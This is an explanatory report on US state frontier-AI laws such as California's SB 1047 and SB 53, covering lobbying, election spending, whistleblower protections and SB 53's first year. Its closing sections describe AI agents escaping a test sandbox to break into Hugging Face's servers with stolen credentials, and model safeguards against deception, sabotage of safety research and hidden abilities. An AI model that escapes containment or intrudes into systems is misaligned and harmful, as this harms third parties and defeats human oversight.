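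*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the bill was weakened after lobbying by the tech industry. The order of events supports this, but it does not show which company or group obtained which change, and Newsom may have wanted some of the changes anyway. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* attributes the 2024 veto to industry lobbying and pressure from national Democratic leaders. That claim calls for similar caution, partly because the center's campaign arm had sponsored the vetoed bill.

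CalMatters' *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (2026) reports that Meta was among the companies that spent record sums on lobbying in 2025, as the industry tried to soften AI rules and influence half a dozen bills on data centers. Lobbying filings don't show how much companies spent on a single bill such as SB 53, because companies report their spending as a total for all the issues they lobby on.

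### OpenAI's subpoenas

In August 2025, while SB 53 was before the legislature, a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena from OpenAI to the home of Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel. OpenAI's lawyers had issued it as part of the company's defense against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, over its plan to restructure as a more conventional business.

Calvin made the subpoena public in October. He wrote that OpenAI had demanded his private messages about SB 53, including those with legislators and former OpenAI employees. He accused the company of using Musk's lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics, and said that Musk had not funded Encode. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, said OpenAI had also demanded to know which journalists, congressional offices and other people his group had talked to about the restructuring.

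Kwon replied for OpenAI that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side, and that the company wanted to know who was funding the groups campaigning against its restructuring. He added that subpoenas are a normal part of litigation. But Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great".

Kwon's explanation is reasonable for the questions about funding, at least in Encode's case, because a party to a lawsuit may want to know whether its opponent is paying for a supposedly independent brief. It is much weaker for the request for messages about SB 53, which had no obvious connection to Musk's claims. Calvin's charge of intimidation depends on OpenAI's motives, which are not clear from the public record. Whatever the motive, a company of OpenAI's size can handle such a dispute far more easily than a nonprofit with a handful of staff. The subpoenas did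 not stop SB 53, which passed a few weeks later.

### Who paid for the election campaigns

Leading the Future, the largest AI election network, began in August 2025. It consists of super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The network wants a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its super PACs raised $80.8 million, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a profile based on federal filings. More than nine tenths of the money came from four people: the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, who gave $25 million together.

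The network's own figures were higher. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that in April the network claimed more than $140 million, including money from affiliated groups. At least one of those groups is a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors.

Two former members of Congress set up Public First Action in late 2025 to counter Leading the Future. It is also a nonprofit that can keep its donors secret, and it works with three super PACs. In June 2026 it said it had raised $80 million, including $20 million from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic gave another $20 million in July, which the company said "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate", according to Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026). The restriction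 probably matters less than it seems, because the group can use this money for lobbying and issue advertising and spend more of its other donors' money on elections.

Meta built its own political committees, mainly to influence state politics. The largest, the American Technology Excellence Project, was meant to fight state AI bills, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026). Meta put $65 million into four super PACs but later took back $25 million, according to a New York Times report cited in Anastasakos' *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (2026). A Meta spokesperson called the refunds "adjustments".

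| Group | Main known donors | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans | Raised $80.8 million; spent $37.6 million on 50 congressional races |
| Public First Action and its super PACs | Anthropic, $40 million; many others undisclosed | Said it had raised $80 million by June 2026; its super PACs had spent $20.8 million by July |
| Meta's four super PACs | Meta | Received $65 million; refunded $25 million |
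| California Leads | Meta and Google | Spent $17 million on California legislative races |

The Public First spending figure comes from Citation Needed's *Networks*. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs from both camps spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and nonprofits on both sides.

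### The campaign against Alex Bores

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, the New York assemblymember who sponsored the RAISE Act. Bores ran in the 2026 Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress and promised to pursue similar legislation there. Leading the Future made him its main target and spent $8.2 million against him.

More than twice as much outside money went to help him. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, puts the total from all pro-safety super PACs at $19 million. Public First's share is less certain. Stan puts it at about $15 million, while Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, puts the combined total for the two rival networks at $21.3 million, which implies about $13 million from Public First.

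Leading the Future argued that Bores was the only candidate in the race whom AI money had bought. It told Newsday that it supports AI regulation but wants Congress to take the lead, and that Anthropic, its investors and the groups it funds were spending millions to send Bores to Washington. The spending figures confirm the millions spent to support him. They do not show that the money changed his views, since he had written the RAISE Act before any of it arrived.

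Bores lost on June 23 to Micah Lasher, who took 39 percent of the vote to Bores's 35, according to City & State (2026). Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and after winning he pledged to pursue much the same AI agenda as Bores. "I won't be taking my cues from either of you," he told the AI companies that had spent money on the race.

The result does not prove that the attacks worked, because Lasher was already expected to win and Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor, had put $10 million behind him. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) notes that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. He then climbed to 35 percent while both sides were advertising. The attacks may have made him famous, the supporting ads may have caused most of the increase, or voters may have warmed to him for other reasons. These effects cannot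 be separated using a single race.

In the race, Leading the Future failed to get a member of Congress who was more skeptical of regulation, and Public First failed to elect the candidate it backed. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians that they will become targets if they lead a push for regulation without the industry's input or, when the money comes from the other side, that they will have financial support if they lead one.

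Illinois legislators did not become more cautious in response to the threat. Edinger (2026), in *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, reports that SB 315 passed with broad support. It passed before the New York primary, when Leading the Future was already spending against Bores, and Governor Pritzker signed it two weeks after Bores lost. This is only modest evidence that the threat failed, because the network was spending on seats in Congress and most Illinois legislators had little reason to expect an attack. A legislator who quietly decides not to introduce a bill also leaves no record.

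### Results in Congress and in Sacramento

The AI networks became cautious after the primaries. Sledge found in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. In the largest exception, committees linked to Leading the Future spent about $5 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

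A group can report a high success rate despite losing many competitive races if it also supports enough safe candidates. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives the example of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's network and the model for Leading the Future. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. White concludes that most of the crypto and AI money in competitive races backed losing candidates.

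Some donors seem to have reached a similar view before the election. Brockman reportedly canceled a further $25 million gift to Leading the Future, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But the AI networks were also campaigning in a bad year for the industry. Voters opposed data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, and Democrats won control of Congress, which hurt the Republicans both camps supported.

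The industry did better in California, where legislators have written frontier laws. *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires' spending in down-ballot races* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that Silicon Valley companies and investors spent at least $50 million on legislative races and that almost all the candidates favored by new tech-backed super PACs won. As a result, at least nine business-backed Democrats will enter the legislature.

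One of the nine is Mark Pulido. Outside groups spent $9.2 million promoting him and attacking Ada Briceño, a labor leader who had the state Democratic Party's endorsement and was well ahead in internal polls. Most of the money came from Airbnb, Meta, Google and the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen. Briceño was eliminated in the primary and blames the spending. Internal polls can overstate support for the campaign that pays for them, but this race is better evidence of the effect of spending than the Bores race, where groups spent on both sides, because here heavy spending favored one side against a less-known opponent.

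KQED's *Across California, Big Tech Spending Led to Election Wins* cites analysts who say the tech committees mostly won by backing Democrats in safe districts. That matters less for these committees than for Fairshake, because the real contest for a safe seat is often between two members of the same party.

It is too early to know how this will affect frontier AI. The donors also care about data centers, cryptocurrency and short-term rentals, and nine legislators out of 120 could not have defeated SB 53, which passed by wide margins. They could have more influence in a committee, and the audit requirement for SB 53 was first proposed in one.

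### What the polls show

Both sides cite polls, but the results on SB 1047 depended heavily on how the question was worded. David Binder Research found that 77 percent of California voters supported the bill in a poll for the Center for AI Safety, whose campaign arm was a sponsor of the bill. The poll described a proposal to make companies test AI models for safety risks. A poll for the California Chamber of Commerce found 28 percent in favor, 46 percent opposed and the rest undecided. Its question warned of a new state agency, heavy fines for small startups and companies leaving California.

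Critics rightly called the Chamber's question badly biased, since the fines it described would mostly have threatened companies spending more than $100 million to train a model. But the Binder question was leading too, because safety testing sounds attractive when no cost is mentioned. The two polls about the same bill differed by 49 points, which suggests that most respondents had no settled opinion of it and were reacting to the description they had just read.

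More general polls are less open to this objection, but they are weaker evidence of what voters think about any particular law. In an NBC News poll from March 2026, 57 percent of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. Gallup found that 70 percent of Americans opposed building AI data centers in their area, mostly out of concern for the environment and quality of life. Someone could hold both views without caring whether a developer publishes a safety framework.

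Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues. AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue but still ranked only 29th. Legislators who vote for a frontier law can expect general approval, but the issue is likely to decide few people's votes.

### Do companies back rules to burden their rivals?

In October 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture usually means that an industry controls its regulator, but Sacks meant that Anthropic was promoting state rules that would hurt startups, which cannot afford the lawyers and safety staff that a large company already has.

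Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed out in reply that SB 53 does little to hurt startups, because its revenue threshold exempts smaller companies from the main duties.

A more plausible version of the charge is that Anthropic supported the law to gain an advantage over its large competitors. Complying costs Anthropic less than it costs a competitor that has neglected its safety documents. The compute threshold may also help Anthropic, because most of its 2026 models fell below it, while a rival that used more computing to train a similar model would have more paperwork. But a safety law is supposed to make careless companies catch up with careful ones, and Anthropic did not invent the threshold, which was already in the first versions of SB 1047. These advantages gave Anthropic a commercial reason to support the law, but they don't show that this was why it did.

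There is better evidence that companies shape rules to suit themselves. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident, the deadline Anthropic had requested for SB 1047. The trade groups got the narrower definition of catastrophic risk they wanted, and OpenAI backed a liability shield in Illinois. These efforts mostly lightened the duties of every large developer and didn't require a plan to damage rivals, which is closer to the ordinary meaning of capture than what Sacks described is.

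Competition between OpenAI and Anthropic probably adds to the hostility. White, quoted by WYSU (2026), said the political fight "really mirrors the corporate competition" between the two. Leading the Future's donors have just as direct an interest in the outcome, because Andreessen Horowitz owns part of OpenAI and Brockman runs the company with Altman.

### Do safety groups speak for a few wealthy donors?

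The suspicion is partly justified. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz gives much of his money through the foundation Open Philanthropy, which has been a major funder of the Center for AI Safety and of AI safety research generally. He was also an early investor in Anthropic. Without a few donors like him, the safety camp would have far fewer full-time staff to draft bills and meet legislators.

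Public First Action is harder to judge because it does not have to name its donors. Citation Needed describes Anthropic as the chief funder of the group's network, but the group says three quarters of its first $80 million came from others. Those others could be thousands of small donors or a few of Anthropic's employees and investors. This lack of disclosure is hard to defend for a movement that wants AI companies to be more transparent.

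However, these groups do not seem to simply represent Anthropic. In July 2024, Encode and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund were sponsoring SB 1047 while Anthropic was refusing to support it as written. Philanthropists may still have influenced which dangers the groups work on. But a donor who already agrees with a group has no need to change its position, and the unions and other organizations that supported SB 53 had their own reasons.

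Their opponents' election money comes from even fewer people, at least where the donors are known. The Campaign Legal Center objects to both camps, arguing that a handful of companies and executives are drowning out everyone else who will have to live with AI. This objection is to how the campaigns are financed, and it would apply equally if the donors were right about the bills.

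## How have whistleblowers and news about safety teams affected the debate?

Insiders' complaints about safety at AI companies have most clearly influenced the bills' whistleblower provisions. The complaints became a public issue in May 2024, when prominent researchers were leaving OpenAI and California's legislature was considering SB 1047. Within a year, California and Congress both had bills to protect people who report dangers at AI companies. But the complaints did not prevent the veto of SB 1047, and the whistleblower clause that became law in SB 53 protects far fewer people than SB 1047 would have.

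### OpenAI in 2024

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team within days. Sutskever did not criticize the company. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Two former colleagues later quoted his remark about safety culture to Governor Newsom in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (Saunders and Kokotajlo, 2024).

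OpenAI answered that it was spreading the team's work across its research groups, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the company had more to do. Leike was well placed to know what resources his team received, but he published no figures, so outsiders could not compare them with the promise.

The company's exit agreements were harder to dispute. Vox reported the same month that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. William Saunders, who had left the Superalignment team in February, later described the terms to a US Senate hearing. According to San Francisco Public Press, he said that staff who signed could not tell anyone they had, and that the penalty for refusing was that "you would lose all the equity you had in the company."

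Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he had not known about the threat. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that allowed OpenAI to take back vested shares. OpenAI says it has since removed the non-disparagement terms, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024). Whistleblowers also complained to the federal Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's agreements discouraged staff from talking to the authorities.

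On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI, and six of the thirteen signed anonymously. The signers argued that ordinary whistleblower law would not help them, because it mostly protects reports of lawbreaking and few laws covered the risks that worried them. They asked companies to stop enforcing non-disparagement agreements, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board and regulators, and not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, welcomed debate and already had an anonymous hotline.

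The letter disclosed no new incident, but its legal argument was sound. A company could violate its own safety policy by releasing a model and still break no law, as California's expert group also pointed out a year later.

### Letters for SB 1047

On August 22, 2024, the day after OpenAI sent its letter opposing SB 1047, Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, another former employee, wrote to Newsom and the leaders of both chambers. They said they had resigned because they no longer trusted OpenAI to develop its systems "safely, honestly, and responsibly". Besides the exit agreements and the departures, they listed a major security breach, the firing of a colleague partly for raising security concerns, and a release of GPT-4 in India that they said violated OpenAI's internal safety procedures.

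Most of the letter's footnotes cited press reports, and Kokotajlo was a source for some of them. The letter therefore mainly gave legislators two named witnesses rather than new facts. The two men conceded that none of the incidents had caused a catastrophe, but said this was only because truly dangerous systems did not exist yet. That may be right, but adequate precautions at OpenAI could also explain the absence of a catastrophe.

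Their reply to OpenAI's policy arguments was stronger. Like other supporters of the bill, they noted that the bill mostly enforced existing promises and that Congress could still override it. They also dismissed the warning that developers would leave California, because OpenAI had made a similar threat over the European Union's AI Act and not carried it out. OpenAI said the letter mischaracterized its position.

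On September 9, a larger group signed a statement backing California's AI bill, including around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). The signers included Geoffrey Hinton, Leike and Rob Keele, the head of legal at Elon Musk's AI company xAI. They warned that the most powerful models might soon make biological weapons easier to obtain and help attackers hit critical infrastructure. They called it "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for such dangers and take reasonable precautions.

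They were a tiny share of these companies' employees. Their statement is still useful evidence, because current employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta were publicly contradicting their employers, which all opposed the bill. Anthropic's staff risked less, since their company had already told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

Both chambers had already passed SB 1047, so the statement was aimed mainly at Newsom, who vetoed the bill less than three weeks later. None of his stated objections concerned its whistleblower clause.

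Between the statement and the veto, Saunders testified to a US Senate subcommittee alongside Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member; Margaret Mitchell, whom Google had fired after she protested a colleague's dismissal; and David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta. Mitchell described a potential whistleblower's position as "you and you alone against a company making a ton of money". Harris, who had advised California legislators, warned that industry lobbyists would arrive at the last minute and make well-meant wording meaningless.

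### Shorter tests and late reports

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing mostly unnamed people familiar with the tests, reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to check new models for dangers, down from months. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it, and that it balanced speed and thoroughness well. Both accounts could be true. Automated tests can check more in a day than a person can in a week, but they may miss dangers that nobody thought to write a test for.

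The complaints about late safety reports were easier to check because anyone could compare the dates. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later, explaining that the first release had been experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying the model did not need one because it was not at the frontier. In late summer, dozens of British lawmakers accused Google of violating its AI safety commitments, according to the AI Safety Newsletter.

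Under SB 53, Google's explanation would no longer excuse a developer, because the law counts a frontier model as deployed once a third party can use it, even if the company calls the release experimental. OpenAI's reason could still excuse a developer whose model fell below the compute threshold. Short testing periods remain legal because the law sets no minimum.

News about safety teams can also make old events seem new. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally* mentions an April 2026 investigation by The New Yorker, which reported that OpenAI had dissolved its Superalignment and AGI-readiness teams. Both teams were gone by the end of 2024, so a reader could count the same closures twice.

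Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI is a sign of how far the accusation of putting products before safety has spread. The state's Republican attorney general, James Uthmeier, accused the company in 2026 of ignoring safety warnings and choosing "the AI race over the safety and security of kids". But the case, brought under consumer and product liability law, concerns harm to ChatGPT's users, so it is not evidence about how OpenAI tests for catastrophic risks. OpenAI has denied wrongdoing in similar cases.

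### Traces in the bills

Some of this influence is documented. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted three paragraphs of the Right to Warn letter at the start of *SB 1047* (2024), its analysis of the bill for a hearing two weeks after the letter. The analysis presents the bill as a way to strengthen companies' "weak obligations" to share what they know. It gets some details of the letter wrong, dating it June 2 and crediting only OpenAI employees.

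In June, SB 1047's whistleblower clause protected employees who told the attorney general that a developer was breaking the bill's rules, and Senator Wiener promised the committee that he would expand it. By the end of August, it also protected contractors and advisers, and it covered reports that a model posed an unreasonable risk even if the developer had broken no rule. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee, said in The Markup's report that she had helped add the protections because insiders felt muzzled. The bill already had a whistleblower clause before her committee amended it, so her account fits the expansion better than the clause's origin.

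The complaints also influenced SB 53, which began mainly as a whistleblower bill. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's April analysis, *SB 53* (2025), quotes a letter in which the bill's sponsors wrote that AI researchers would probably be the first to notice a danger, but broad non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements could stop them from reporting it. The sponsors did not single out OpenAI's agreements, though these were the best-known example. The committee received no timely opposition to the bill.

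In *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Senator Chuck Grassley's office gave restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements as the reason for a federal bill.

For other provisions, the link is only plausible. SB 53 requires a transparency report by the day of a model's release, which looks like a response to the late reports of 2025. But California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), written that September, justified the reports on other grounds, citing wide variation in the detail of model cards and comparing secrecy about AI risks to the tobacco industry's concealment of the link between smoking and cancer.

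### Who can report what under SB 53

SB 53 bars every frontier developer, large or small, from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who makes certain reports. A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The clause, as reproduced by FindLaw, protects reports that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated SB 53. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the claim but does not have to be right.

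The employee can go to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The law does not protect someone who goes to a journalist or posts the information online.

Large developers must also let covered employees report the same problems anonymously through an internal channel. The company must give the employee who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except for any officer or director accused in the report.

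*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research institute LawAI, praises the reports to directors but finds gaps in the anonymous reporting channel. Nothing explicitly stops a company from trying to identify an anonymous employee, which may be easy if only a small safety team can use the channel. An employee needs only good faith to use it, but must have reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. Someone who properly reports an honest but poorly founded suspicion could therefore have no claim under the anti-retaliation clause if the company identified and fired them.

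Employees can sue over retaliation. If they show that their report contributed to a dismissal, for example, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A court can order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and can make it pay the employee's legal fees if the employee wins. These rules are more likely to deter a company than the state fine for retaliation, which LawAI puts at no more than $10,000 per violation. A $10,000 fine is 0.002 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year.

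### The narrowing of September 2025

Legislators rewrote the whistleblower clause between September 2 and 5, 2025, about a week before the final votes. Earlier drafts had covered any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer, San Francisco Public Press reports. The amendments removed contractors, and the Assembly privacy committee noted that outside testers and auditors lost their protection as a result. The committee held another hearing on September 11, but each side could call only two witnesses, with two minutes each, according to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025).

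It is only partly clear who wanted the change. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, said AI companies had raised concerns with Wiener's team about trade secrets and bad publicity. He defended the compromise, saying that if too many people had protection, more might use it unfairly. Wiener said he could not recall the details, and his office declined to name those involved.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two other trade groups still objected to the narrowed clause. They argued that existing law was robust enough and cited the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but that federal law is mainly about fraud against shareholders. They also said that a special rule for one industry would cause confusion, but such rules are common. San Francisco Public Press found that federal laws for aviation, cars and railroads protect both employees and contractors who report hazards. The groups also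 argued, with some force, that researchers often disagree about what is dangerous, so nobody could be sure which reports the law protected.

Critics on the other side thought the clause now left out most workers. The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers in the technology industry, called the narrower scope concerning. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a local advocacy group, objected that the clause covered only certain people reporting certain threats. The criticism about who is protected is fair. LawAI thinks a court might read the definition broadly enough to include anyone working on information security, or narrowly enough to include only part of a safety team, so employees can't be sure whether they are covered until a court decides.

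The law's text protects employees who report a danger before it has harmed anyone, and they need reasonable cause rather than proof. San Francisco Public Press concluded that the law gives no protection before harm occurs, and Rosenberg also said that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage a risk would cause. The requirement of actual injury, however, is in the definition of a critical safety incident, which the whistleblower clause uses only to identify the covered employees. LawAI makes a milder and more convincing version of the objection, that employees may stay silent because they cannot tell whether a new kind of risk could kill more than 50 people in a single incident.

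Supporters of the final text reply that California's general whistleblower law still protects every employee who reports a violation of law to the government or a manager. The AI Safety Newsletter pointed out that the law also covers reports of SB 53 violations, and SB 53 expressly preserves these rights.

Suppose a product engineer at Larkspur, the fictional developer from earlier sections, learns that managers skipped a safety test the company had promised in its framework. Skipping the test violates SB 53, so the general law protects the engineer for telling the attorney general. If Larkspur had never promised the test, neither law would protect the engineer for reporting that the untested model seemed dangerous. Neither law would protect a contractor in either case. The reply is right about lawbreaking, but ordinary employees can safely report less when their company promises little in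 its framework.

The clause would also have done little to protect the people who started the debate. Leike posted his criticism online, Vox published OpenAI's documents, and the Right to Warn signers wrote an open letter. SB 53 protects none of these disclosures. It bars agreements that prevent covered employees from going to the authorities, but it does not stop a company from asking departing staff to promise never to criticize it in public.

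### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York relies on its existing whistleblower law, which is broader than California's. New York's law covers contractors as well as employees, and protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety" without requiring a threat to more than 50 people. According to the California committee, the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had its own protections for employees and contractors, with penalties of $10,000 per violation.

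Illinois's SB 315 has a separate section on whistleblowers. The state's general whistleblower law, which Illinois expanded effective 2025, also protects employees who in good faith report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

These differences matter less than they seem to, because employment law usually depends on where a person works. People in New York can read a transparency report published for California, but New York's whistleblower law does little for an engineer in San Francisco, where many frontier developers have their staff. A federal law would cover employees in every state.

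Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. MeriTalk lists three Democrats and two other Republicans as the bill's first co-sponsors. The bill would protect current and former employees who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations to the federal government, including Congress. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups endorsed it in a letter to the Senate's labor committee. But as of June 2026, Legisletter's *S. 1792* recorded no action on the bill since its referral to that committee in May 2025.

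| | SB 53's clause | California's general law | New York's general law | Proposed federal act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | All employees | Employees and contractors | Current and former employees |
| What they can report | Dangers from catastrophic risk; violations of SB 53 | Violations of any law | Violations of law; substantial and specific dangers to the public | AI security vulnerabilities and AI violations |
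| Whom they can tell | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers, covered colleagues who can investigate | Government agencies, managers, colleagues who can investigate | Supervisors and public bodies | Congress, the Justice Department, managers |
| Remedies include | Court orders and legal fees | Damages and court orders | Reinstatement and back pay | Reinstatement and double back pay |

### How far to trust insiders

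Insiders know things that outsiders cannot check, such as whether a company ran a promised test or ignored a bad result. But the evidence for the claims made since 2024 varies greatly in strength. The facts about OpenAI's exit agreements are the best established, because the documents became public and the company changed the terms. Leike's complaint is the judgment of one well-placed person, and the report on shorter tests relies on sources that readers cannot assess.

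Departures are weaker evidence, because people leave for many reasons. Sutskever had voted to remove Altman as chief executive in November 2023, and he started his own AI company a month after resigning. He may have been worried about safety, but the failed attempt to remove Altman could explain his departure just as well.

Those who speak out may also have interests. Leike joined Anthropic, a direct competitor, within weeks of leaving OpenAI. Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project, which later supported SB 53. But he had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement even though he expected refusing to cost him most of his family's wealth, so he was hardly speaking out for money. Financial interests more often encourage silence, because employees with valuable shares have good reason not to damage the company. The silence of most staff is therefore poor evidence that nothing is wrong.

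The end of a safety team is particularly hard to interpret because the announcement looks much the same whether the company is abandoning the work or moving it closer to the engineers who build the models. To tell which, outsiders would need to know how many people still do the work, how much computing power they have, and whether they can delay a release. SB 53 requires large developers to describe their internal governance, but not to publish staff numbers or computing budgets.

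The attorney general can investigate a confidential report by demanding company records, which a newspaper cannot do. But the public will learn much less from such a report than from a news story, because covered employees' reports to the attorney general are exempt from public records requests, as are incident reports.

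## How has SB 53 fared in its first year?

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and faced two serious tests within seven months, both involving OpenAI. In February, a dispute arose over whether the company had followed its own safety framework. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's systems, and the state concluded that SB 53 did not require a report. California sued OpenAI in November under two much older laws.

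### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach the "high" cybersecurity category in OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. A model in that category codes well enough that it could help someone do serious damage by hacking, especially on a large scale.

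OpenAI's framework calls for extra safeguards to keep such models from misbehaving, for example by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards. If that is true and the framework required them, OpenAI violated SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards were not required. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intended meaning in the model's system card (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI reads the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when a model has high cyber capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company concluded from indirect tests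 and its own experts' judgment that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy.

Critics disputed both parts of this answer. Nathan Calvin of Encode wrote that the wording did not look ambiguous to him, and that OpenAI should have admitted it had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked long-range autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks alone. OpenAI has said it has no definitive way to measure this kind of autonomy.

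The timing is awkward for OpenAI. The company could have fixed the wording before the release, since SB 53 let it revise its framework at any time. Instead, it explained the rule in the system card for the model whose release depended on that rule. If the explanation materially changed the rule, OpenAI had to publish a revised framework. Otherwise, the original wording still applied, and a court would have to decide what it meant.

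SB 53 has no rule for interpreting an unclear framework. In contract cases, courts often interpret ambiguous wording against the party that wrote it, which would favor the critics. But courts are reluctant to penalize a company for breaking a rule that did not clearly forbid what it did. SB 53's good-faith exemption would only partly protect OpenAI, because it covers false statements but not failure to follow the framework.

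The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would not confirm or deny an investigation. Nolan put the potential penalties in the millions of dollars. The law caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so to reach that amount the state would have to prove several violations or persuade a court to count one continuing breach more than once.

Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The floor is low, since developers write their own plans and can rewrite them. The dispute also showed that OpenAI's safeguards, as the company interpreted them, depended on an ability it could not measure directly, a weakness harder to fix than vague wording. Outsiders could compare the framework with the system card, but they could not repeat the internal tests or question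 the experts. An auditor like those Illinois will require might at least see the test results.

Americans for Responsible Innovation predicted in November 2025 that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. In this case, a watchdog group found the discrepancy within days by reading public documents. OpenAI had published documents of both kinds before any state required them, so SB 53's main contribution was that the discrepancy might now break the law, where before it could only have led to accusations of hypocrisy.

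### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models in a sandbox, a computing environment supposed to be isolated from the internet. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes the protections of its public models during such experiments. A model that refuses to hack reveals little about how well it could, but testing without these protections makes safety depend heavily on the sandbox.

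The sandbox failed, and agents running on the models reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI said the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to get into Hugging Face's servers (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state says the attack lasted about two and a half days.

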